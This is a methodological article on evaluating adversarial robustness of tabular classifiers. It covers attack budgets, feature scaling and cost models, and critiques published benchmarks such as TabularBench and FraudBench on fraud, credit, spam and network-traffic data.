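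Fixed prices make robust accuracy fall in steps as the budget grows. In the researchers' cost model for card fraud, changing the device type costs $0.10, changing the email domain costs $0.20 and getting a different type of payment card costs $20. A $10 budget therefore allows only the same changes as a $0.30 budget. The attack's average success rate across three models was 45 percent with $10 and 57 percent with $30, which is enough for a different type of card.

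The reward also varies from row to row. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 can spend up to $150 to get a $200 transaction approved, but up to $1,950 on a $2,000 transaction. A single ε for all rows doesn't reflect this. Networks trained on the home-loan data with one spending limit for every application had little extra protection against attackers who seek a profit, and at one of the limits tested, the training increased the attackers' profit. Networks trained with limits based on the size of each loan did better against these attackers and also resisted attackers with a fixed budget.

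A defender rarely knows the true prices. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* argues that a lower bound on them is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays low prices will also withstand one who pays more. Lower bounds can support a claim about one model, but they can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the cheapest way to fool model A is to get a new phone number, and the cheapest way to fool model B is to get a new email address. If the defender's lower bounds are $5 for the number and $8 for the address, B looks more robust. If the true prices are $50 and $8, A is more robust. The defender can still correctly say that fooling either model costs at least $5.

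The paper's prices come partly from darknet listings and partly from guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that their defence depends on strong assumptions about the attacker's aims, costs and budget. Even rough prices can be useful, though, because they identify columns that an attacker can change cheaply. The lender can then check whether the model needs those columns. On the Twitter data, a model that ignored every column the attacker could change was 77.3 percent accurate, compared with 77.5 percent for the full model, so there was little reason to develop a defence. On the home-loan data, ignoring such columns reduced accuracy from 68.0 to 55.6 percent.

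### A scale with no outside reference point

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise spread scaling in a different setting, the explanations that lenders give to rejected applicants. They object that scaling features by the training data, such as by the MAD, has no reference point outside the data. One lender's scaling might treat a year of employment as equal to $5,000 of income, and a competitor with different customers might treat it as equal to $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different advice.

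A different rate between years and dollars can also reverse a robustness ranking, as it did for the charity. This matters less when a tester compares several models on one table, because the rate is the same for all of them and the tester can publish it. It matters more when someone applies the ranking to another lender's customers. Two lenders could make their tests comparable by taking their IQRs from a shared reference dataset, but the shared scale still wouldn't reflect how hard the changes are to make.

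Barocas and colleagues suggest that the most sensible outside reference is what a change costs in money, effort or time, but they add that this cost differs between people. An applicant with a better job offer can raise their income within weeks, while another might need a year. Cost also depends on honesty, because an applicant needs six months to gain six months of employment but can falsely claim them on the form immediately, unless the lender checks. A tester who uses costs therefore has to specify whose costs they are and what the lender verifies.

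### Impossible rows inside the box

Barocas and colleagues also point out that a single action can change several features. A new job may raise a person's income but reset their length of employment to zero. An L∞ box lets the attacker change each column separately, so it includes rows in which a new job has raised someone's income and also increased their length of employment.

Mahalanobis distance deals with part of this problem. If δ is the list of changes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the size of the change is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). For two standardised features with correlation ρ, both changing by an amount a, this gives

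- a × √(2 / (1 + ρ)) if they move in the same direction
- a × √(2 / (1 − ρ)) if they move in opposite directions

In the German credit data, Erdemir and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between loan size and repayment period. If both features move by half a standard deviation, an L∞ budget treats the change the same whether they move in the same direction or in opposite directions, but its Mahalanobis size is 0.56 in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

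But a fraudster could still request a larger loan with a shorter repayment period, even though the combination is unusual, and a test that excludes it might miss a real attack. A few extreme rows can also distort the covariance matrix, just as they can distort the standard deviation. And if two features are almost perfectly correlated, a Mahalanobis budget allows almost no change that separates them. This makes sense for age and year of birth, but probably not for two bank balances that happened to move together in the past. The tester should keep using explicit rules for relationships that must always hold, and can combine them with any of these budgets.

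### What a reviewer would notice

A feature's spread is a poor guide to which changes people will notice. Dates of birth may vary by decades across a bank's customers, but an officer with the applicant's passport would catch a change of one day.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, assume that an expert pays most attention to the features that matter most for the decision. A loan officer will look closely at income but may ignore the number of pets. Their attack is LowProFool, which searches for changes with a small correlation-weighted norm. They compared it with DeepFool, an attack originally designed for images that minimises the ordinary L2 norm, on four financial datasets. These are the average sizes of successful changes on the German credit data:

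| Attack | Success rate | L2 size | Weighted L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowProFool | 94% | 0.344 | 0.039 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.210 | 0.076 |

On all four datasets, DeepFool made smaller changes than LowProFool by the ordinary norm and larger ones by the weighted norm. Across the datasets, LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in the ordinary norm. The comparison slightly favours LowProFool, because each attack's average leaves out the rows on which it failed, and LowProFool failed more often.

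No loan officers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show which changes a person would have missed. Ballet and colleagues chose correlation because it is simple and might reproduce an expert's intuition, but note that other measures are possible. The training budget based on correlation reverses these weights because it protects the features on which the model relies most, while LowProFool is meant to avoid the features that a reviewer checks.

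He and colleagues divide imperceptibility into seven properties drawn from earlier research. Four have formulas: the distance from the original row, the number of altered features, the Mahalanobis distance, and a "sensitivity" score that divides each numeric feature's change by its standard deviation and sums the results. They assess the other three by checking in individual examples whether an attack leaves fixed features unchanged, keeps values realistic and preserves relationships between features. Scaling by spread directly addresses only the sensitivity score.

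These properties can conflict. In a table with 25 numeric columns, suppose an attacker moves every column by 0.1 standard deviations. This fits an L∞ budget of 0.1 but alters all 25 features, with a sensitivity score of 2.5. Moving a single column by 0.5 standard deviations exceeds the budget but alters only one feature, with a score of 0.5. A reviewer who checks a few columns at random would be more likely to miss the single-column change.

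The number of changed features can also be misleading without the success rate. On census data with 12 features, He and colleagues found that the C&W attack changed an average of 3.1 features when attacking a neural network, while DeepFool changed 4.7. But C&W succeeded on only 45 percent of rows, compared with 85 percent for DeepFool.

### The same limits for every model

A fair ranking requires the same limits for every model, whichever purpose the tester chooses. But a shared set of changes can favour a model trained against those changes. For example, in a test with IQR-based limits, a network trained on changes of up to 0.1 IQRs in every column can have an advantage over one trained to resist changes with a low attacker cost.

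This can be fair, because such training is good preparation if the shared set describes the attacks the lender expects. It is more of a problem when the set is only a convenient substitute, as an IQR box often is, because part of the model's lead may disappear against real attacks. For example, the networks that trained with one spending limit did badly against profit-seeking attackers.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* offers some evidence on how large this advantage can be. The researchers trained one spam detector with a uniform budget and another with a Mahalanobis budget based on benign accounts. They then computed certificates for both detectors under several budgets. The table shows the percentage of rows that they could certify:

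| Budget in the certificate | Bound: uniform training | Bound: Mahalanobis training | Smoothing: uniform training | Smoothing: Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34.7 | 43.0 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Importance | 72.6 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| Correlation | 76.8 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 67.1 |
| Mahalanobis, benign rows | 80.2 | 81.3 | 66.5 | 90.1 |

The detector with Mahalanobis training led in every comparison, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the budget. With smoothing, the lead grew from 10.8 points under the uniform budget to 23.7 points under the budget used in its training, as expected if training for the test helps. With the calculated bound, the lead shrank from 8.2 points under the uniform budget to 1.1 points under the training budget. Whether a model appears to benefit from a test that matches its training therefore depends on the method.

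The budget alone can also change a model's score substantially. With the calculated bound, the share of certified rows for the uniformly trained detector rose from 34.7 to 80.2 percent without any change to the detector. The researchers interpret the larger certification margins as tighter bounds, but each certificate covers a different set of changes, and some sets may be easier to withstand.

A model can even do worse than another on the type of attack it was trained against. Erdemir and colleagues attacked spam detectors using PGD with a uniform L2 budget of 0.5. When the average change in training was 0.3, the detector trained with the uniform budget caught 30.5 percent of the altered rows, while the one trained with the Mahalanobis budget caught 61.8 percent. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers matched the training budgets by the average size of the changes, so Mahalanobis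 training could include some changes larger than the uniform limit. A third detector, whose training changes had to satisfy both limits, caught 47.9 percent.

To check whether a model leads because it trained with the budget used in the test, the tester can find out which budget each model trained with and repeat the comparison under each one. It also helps to test with a set of changes that none of the models has trained against, such as changes limited by attacker cost or examples from a real attack. If the models rank in the same order in every test, the match between training and testing probably doesn't explain the lead.

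## Checking published robustness comparisons

Most readers can't rerun the attacks in a published comparison, but the paper often gives enough detail to judge how far to trust its ranking of models. Five questions help with that judgment. How large a change does ε allow in each feature's original units? Were the allowed changes the same for every model? Does the ranking hold at other budgets? Was the attack strong enough for each model? Does random noise of the same size do as much damage as the attack?

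Five studies show how these checks work. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked five types of neural network, and Djilani and colleagues reused those networks when they tested foundation models. Scholten compared TabPFN with linear models and small neural networks. *FraudBench* covers models of financial risk. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked two foundation models and XGBoost on network traffic.

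| Study | Models | Norm | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonetto and colleagues | Five neural networks | L2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5 |
| Djilani and colleagues | Two foundation models, five neural networks, two tree ensembles | Not stated | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 |
| Scholten | TabPFN, two linear models, two neural networks | L∞ | Up to 4 |
| *FraudBench* | A neural network, XGBoost, a mixed ensemble | L∞ | 0.1 by default |
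| Nassiri and colleagues | TabPFN-2.5, TabICL, XGBoost | L∞ | 0.05 to 0.5 |

Each comparison scales the columns in only one way, so its results can support claims about the models under that scaling, but they can't show whether another scaling would rank the models differently.

### What ε allows in the original units

The main L2 budget in TabularBench is 0.5. Converting this to years or dollars requires knowing what the preprocessing divides each column by. If every column runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move one column by half its range, or 64 columns by a sixteenth of their range each, because √(64 × (1/16)²) = 0.5. In the log-normal column used earlier, half the range is about 22.5, or 15.5 IQRs. If the preprocessing divides by the standard deviation instead, the attacker can move that column by at most 1.08, or 0.74 IQRs, which is about a twentieth as far.

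An L2 budget also allows less change per feature in a wider table. The loan dataset in TabularBench has 28 features and the malware dataset has 24,222. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.5 evenly can change each loan feature by 0.094, but each malware feature by only 0.003.

The malware features include the libraries and functions that a program imports. If the table records each import as 0 or 1, adding one is a change of 1 when columns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and of at least 2 when they are divided by their standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 in such a column. Both changes exceed the budget, so an attack can't add even one import. All five networks kept a robust accuracy of 93 to 97 percent on this dataset without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that malware models are completely robust and leave the dataset out of their study of improved defences,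 but the high scores may be due to the budget.

Djilani and colleagues also use ε = 0.5 but don't name the norm or say how they scaled the columns. Their attack formula uses the sign of each gradient, as L∞ attacks usually do. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker could change all 186 features of the intensive care dataset by 0.5 at once. That change has an L2 norm of 6.8, nearly 14 times the budget in TabularBench.

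The paper appears to use the same L2 budget as TabularBench. Both report robust accuracy for the same five networks on the same three datasets, and 14 of the 15 pairs of results differ by less than 2.5 percentage points. Such close agreement would be unlikely if one paper had allowed much larger perturbations than the other.

The exception is STG, a network that learns which features to use. Its robust accuracy on the intensive care data is 50.3 percent in TabularBench and 63.6 percent in the later paper. TabularBench also gives 50.3 percent for another network, VIME, so the STG figure may be a copying error. The discrepancy affects the ranking, because a third network, RLN, is first in TabularBench with 60.9 percent but second to STG in the later paper.

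Budgets in standard deviations are easier to convert, but the result depends on which rows were used to calculate the standard deviation. Nassiri and colleagues use 2,000 rows, half of them attack traffic. Suppose a column has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the class means are 6 apart. Its overall standard deviation is 3.16 in the balanced sample, but would be 2.06 if attacks made up a tenth of the rows. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can move the column by 1.58 in the first case and 1.03 in the second. The researchers also draw a new sample for each of their five trials, so the limits in original units vary slightly between trials, but they are the same for all three models within a trial.

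*FraudBench* shows how differently one budget can apply to different tables. It standardises the numeric columns, gives each category a column of its own, and then lets the attacker change every column by 0.1. The L2 sizes below are calculated from the number of processed columns:

| Dataset | Original columns | Processed columns | L2 size of the largest change | Positive rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
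| CCFD, card fraud | 30 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS, online fraud | 392 | 537 | 2.32 | 3.5% |
| LCLD, loan default | 63 | 188 | 1.37 | 20% |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 11 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.6% |

Most of the CCFD columns are principal components that hide the original data, so nobody outside the company that released it can say what 0.1 standard deviations means for a cardholder. Most of the 75 processed columns in Sparkov represent categories, such as a customer's state. As with the L2 budget discussed earlier, ε = 0.1 is too small to change one category to another. But an attack that ignores the rules for valid categories can still make a model's predictions wrong by changing dozens of these columns slightly.

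This budget is also too small to trigger one of the defences in FraudBench for most values. The defence clips numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a change of 0.1 standard deviations can take a value past that limit only if it was already at least 2.9 standard deviations away. FraudBench finds this defence unreliable.

The falls of 12.5 and 99.1 percent in a neural model's precision-recall score, mentioned earlier, are hard to compare because a random ranking scores about the share of positive rows, which differs between datasets. A model that falls from 0.8 to that level loses 99.8 percent of its score on CCFD but only 75 percent on LCLD. Comparisons between models on the same dataset don't have this problem.

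### The same limits and the same rows

Scholten's comparison passes this check because every model uses the same standardised columns and the same ε. The thesis doesn't limit perturbed values to valid ranges, so a tumour's area could become negative, but this applies equally to every model.

Nassiri and colleagues use limits that could differ slightly between models. Their attack keeps each column within the range of the rows under attack, and they attack only the rows that a given model classifies correctly. If just one model correctly classifies a row with an extreme value, the attacker gets a wider range against that model. All three models are more than 99 percent accurate on unaltered data, so the attacked rows are nearly the same for each, but a single row can set the range of a skewed column.

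In *FraudBench*, requiring the attack on IEEE-CIS to produce rows that obey the dataset's rules increased the number of valid, successful attacks. Freezing the columns an attacker can't control then reduced that number, so a reader should check that the same columns were frozen for every model.

The attacker should also have the same knowledge in each result being compared. Djilani and colleagues usually give the attacker the exact labelled rows that a foundation model uses as context. On the loan data, this reduced TabPFN's robust accuracy to 9.2 percent. When the attacker built the attack from a different sample of the same data, robust accuracy was 32.6 percent. With only a tenth of the original context, it was 46.0 percent. These differences are larger than those between most models on that dataset.

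The choice of rows can also produce a misleading winner. Djilani and colleagues count only rows of the positive class, so a model that always predicts that class gets a perfect score under any attack, norm or scale. After adversarial training, TabNet scored 100 percent on HELOC, a dataset about homeowners' credit, because it predicted the positive class for every row, according to a footnote.

Robust accuracy also depends on how many rows a model gets right before the attack. On the loan data, the attack reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9 to 10.3 percent and TabICL's from 59.6 to 10.2 percent. XGBoost's robust accuracy is 0.1 points higher, but TabICL kept a larger share of its correct predictions (17 percent, compared with 15 percent for XGBoost). A reader who cares about resistance to attack rather than overall accuracy would rank TabICL first.

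### Results at more than one budget

TabularBench reports a model that does well at one budget and fails at a larger one. On the dataset of web addresses, the adversarially trained TabNet had a robust accuracy of 91.8 percent at ε = 0.5, the best of the five adversarially trained networks. At ε = 5 its robust accuracy fell to zero, while a version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40 percent. But if the columns run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 5 lets an attacker move 25 of the 63 features across their full range. Failing under such a large change isn't necessarily a flaw, so the reader still has to decide which budgets are realistic.

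Scholten compared TabPFN with two small neural networks on synthetic data, at budgets up to 1 standard deviation. Under PGD, TabPFN was clearly the most vulnerable up to about 0.7, but the gap narrowed at larger budgets and the error bars overlapped. Each dataset had only 25 test rows, so one row changes a result by about 4 percentage points. One of the networks had trained on changes of up to 0.1 and did only slightly better than the other. This is weak evidence about adversarial training at larger budgets, because most of the test used changes several times as large as those in training.

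If robust accuracy stops falling as ε grows, that also needs an explanation. Djilani and colleagues found that doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 made almost no difference to the robust accuracy of TabPFN and TabICL, except on the intensive care data. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they report the strong effect of ε mentioned earlier and add that foundation models follow similar trends.

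A flat curve may mean that the remaining rows are safe, perhaps because the dataset's rules or fixed columns block every harmful change. It may also mean that the attack stops searching too soon. On the web addresses, increasing the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models, so many rows that had survived were not safe. On the loan data, the extra rounds made no meaningful difference. This is more consistent with the rules or fixed columns protecting the remaining rows, although a different attack might still succeed.

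### An attack strong enough for each model

Djilani and colleagues ran CAPGD alone and then CAA, which follows it with the genetic search. These are the four models that resisted CAPGD best on the web addresses:

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| STG | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 54.4 | 47.1 |
| TabPFN | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |

TabICL appears to be the most robust of the seven models that CAPGD can test when that attack is used alone, but it ranks fourth under CAA, which is a stronger attack. Both tests use the same models, rows and budget, so the change in ranking is due to the attack.

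A weak attack can also make a defence look effective. Djilani and colleagues propose replacing rows in a foundation model's context with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. When they used CAPGD to make those rows, TabPFN's robust accuracy on the web addresses rose from 47.6 to 94.7 percent under CAPGD, but only from 25.2 to 25.9 percent under CAA. Making the rows with CAA raised robust accuracy under CAA to 69.4 percent.

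Even CAA can miss damaging changes that it finds when attacking another model. On the loan data, the random forest had a robust accuracy of 27.5 percent under CAA, second only to STG at 52.6 percent. Rows that CAA had altered to fool VIME reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5 percent. When models are ranked by their lowest result across all nine sources of altered rows, the forest drops from second to fifth, behind XGBoost and both foundation models. Reusing saved rows takes almost no computing time, whereas a full CAA attack on a foundation model took about an hour on a graphics processor.

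The gap Scholten found between direct and transferred attacks for TabPFN on the Wisconsin breast cancer data persists at budgets above the ε = 0.25 described earlier. The table shows for how many of the 142 test rows the attacks changed the prediction to a wrong one, with ε in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the reported transfer rates.

| ε | Direct attack on TabPFN | Direct attack on logistic regression | Rows from the second attack that also fool TabPFN |
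|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 39 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 94 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 122 | 117 |
| 1 | 56 | 133 | 129 |

At ε = 0.5, TabPFN appears to have a robust accuracy of 81 percent under direct attack, compared with 30 percent for logistic regression and 25 percent for a linear support vector machine. But 96 rows built against the support vector machine also fool TabPFN, so its true robust accuracy is at most 32 percent. Nearly all of its apparent lead came from the weakness of the direct attack on it. The linear models' scores were not inflated in this way, because PGD easily finds the worst input change for a linear model.

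The experiment shows that the direct attack greatly overestimated TabPFN's robustness at this scale. It doesn't show how the models would rank if the limits were set in IQRs, but that would be easy to test by moving each feature by ε times its IQR in the direction that most harms logistic regression, then giving the new rows to TabPFN.

Scholten repeated the transfer test on four other datasets, using the single-step FGSM attack because PGD took too long. The result was much the same on Spambase, a spam-detection dataset. At ε = 0.25, the direct attack fooled TabPFN on 404 of 1,151 rows, while the attack transferred from logistic regression fooled it on about 796.

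On Ionosphere, with 88 test rows, TabPFN kept more of its lead. At ε = 0.25, the attack fooled logistic regression on 66 rows, and 30 of those perturbed rows also fooled TabPFN. TabPFN may really be more robust there at small budgets, although a stronger attack could show that it isn't. On Haberman's Survival, with 77 test rows, TabPFN looked worse than the linear models from the start. At ε = 1, direct attacks fooled it on 36 rows, compared with 7 for logistic regression and 6 for the support vector machine.

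An attack may also have no effect because it cannot work on a given type of model. CAPGD relies on gradients, and XGBoost has no useful ones, so *FraudBench* marks CAPGD's results on XGBoost as equivalent to no attack and evaluates that model mainly with Square Attack. A reader who misses this could mistake XGBoost's unchanged score for strong robustness.

FraudBench also shows how many successful changes an attack can miss when the rules for valid rows are applied only after it finishes. On the loan data, discarding invalid rows after the attack left an average of 3.7 successful changes. Correcting rows during the attack produced an average of 2,832.3 under the same budget, even though the attack could no longer change the columns outside a borrower's control. The first figure is low because the attack wasted attempts on invalid rows, so it is weak evidence of how well the model resists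 valid changes.

Nassiri and colleagues treat the three models more evenly. For each model, they train a small neural network to imitate its predictions, run a 50-step attack on the imitation, and test the altered rows on the original model. The steps are long enough to avoid the step-size problem described earlier. But the procedure may work better for one model than another, because a smooth network might imitate a foundation model more closely than it imitates a tree ensemble's sharp thresholds.

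As a check, the paper reports that each imitation agrees with its model on about 98 to 99 percent of unaltered rows. This isn't very informative on such easy datasets, because two models that are each 99 percent accurate on a two-class dataset must agree on at least 98 percent of its rows, however much their predictions differ just outside the data. The attack results show that all three models are vulnerable, but they don't establish which is the most robust.

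### Random noise of the same size

An attack is supposed to find a direction of change that causes errors. If random changes within the same limits cause errors just as often, the search has added nothing. Either the attack is too weak to find a useful direction, or the model is so fragile that the direction hardly matters. Random changes cause errors on few rows in the first case and many in the second, so the two are easy to tell apart.

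Djilani and colleagues include an "identity attack" that leaves every row unchanged. It shows how many errors a model makes anyway, but not how it responds to noise. Nassiri and colleagues add a noise test. They change every column by a random amount between −ε and ε, then subtract the share of rows that noise fools from the share that the attack fools. The table gives some of these gaps in percentage points, averaged over five trials:

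| Model | CIC-IDS2017 traffic | N-BaIoT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 (largest) | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 (largest) |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05; 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05; 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 (largest) | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 (largest); 38.6 at ε = 0.50 |

On CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.50, the attack fooled TabICL on many rows, but noise fooled it almost as often. Nassiri and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to changes, which a reader without the noise test might mistake for a special weakness found by the attack. The pattern is reversed on N-BaIoT, where the gap between attack and noise is almost zero at the smallest budget and large at the biggest, so the sensitivity isn't a fixed property of TabICL.

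The gap between the attack and noise success rates shouldn't be used to rank models. It can be close to zero because neither the attack nor the noise works, or because both work on nearly every row. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack succeeded on 64.7 percent of rows and noise on 26.1 percent. A model with rates of 40 and 1.4 percent would have the same gap of 38.6 points but be much more robust. Papers should therefore report both rates.

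The noise in this test is also weaker than the attack under the same budget, because a successful attack often pushes columns to their limits, while the random changes average only half of ε. In a linear model with the 75 columns of the CIC-IDS2017 table, the worst change has about 15 times the effect of typical noise of this kind, based on the earlier calculation for random errors. This difference makes the near-tie for TabICL more striking. A stricter test would move every column by the full ε and choose only the direction at random.

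The scale might explain part of this result. Network traffic often includes columns with a few enormous values, which inflate the standard deviation. For example, a log-normal column whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 has a median of 1, an IQR of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 54. At ε = 0.5, the noise can change a value by up to 27, or 7.5 IQRs, and an average upward change moves a row from the median to the 91st percentile. If the limit were half an IQR, an average upward change would move it only to the 63rd.

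A model may well make errors when random changes move ordinary rows so far in many columns at once. Nassiri and colleagues held the scale fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened to TabICL. Repeating the noise test with limits in IQRs would help answer this. The test needs only new predictions from the same three models, with no gradients or search, so it would take much less compute than repeating the attacks. The tester would have to deal with any columns whose IQR is zero before comparing the results, since freezing them would also reduce the damage from noise.
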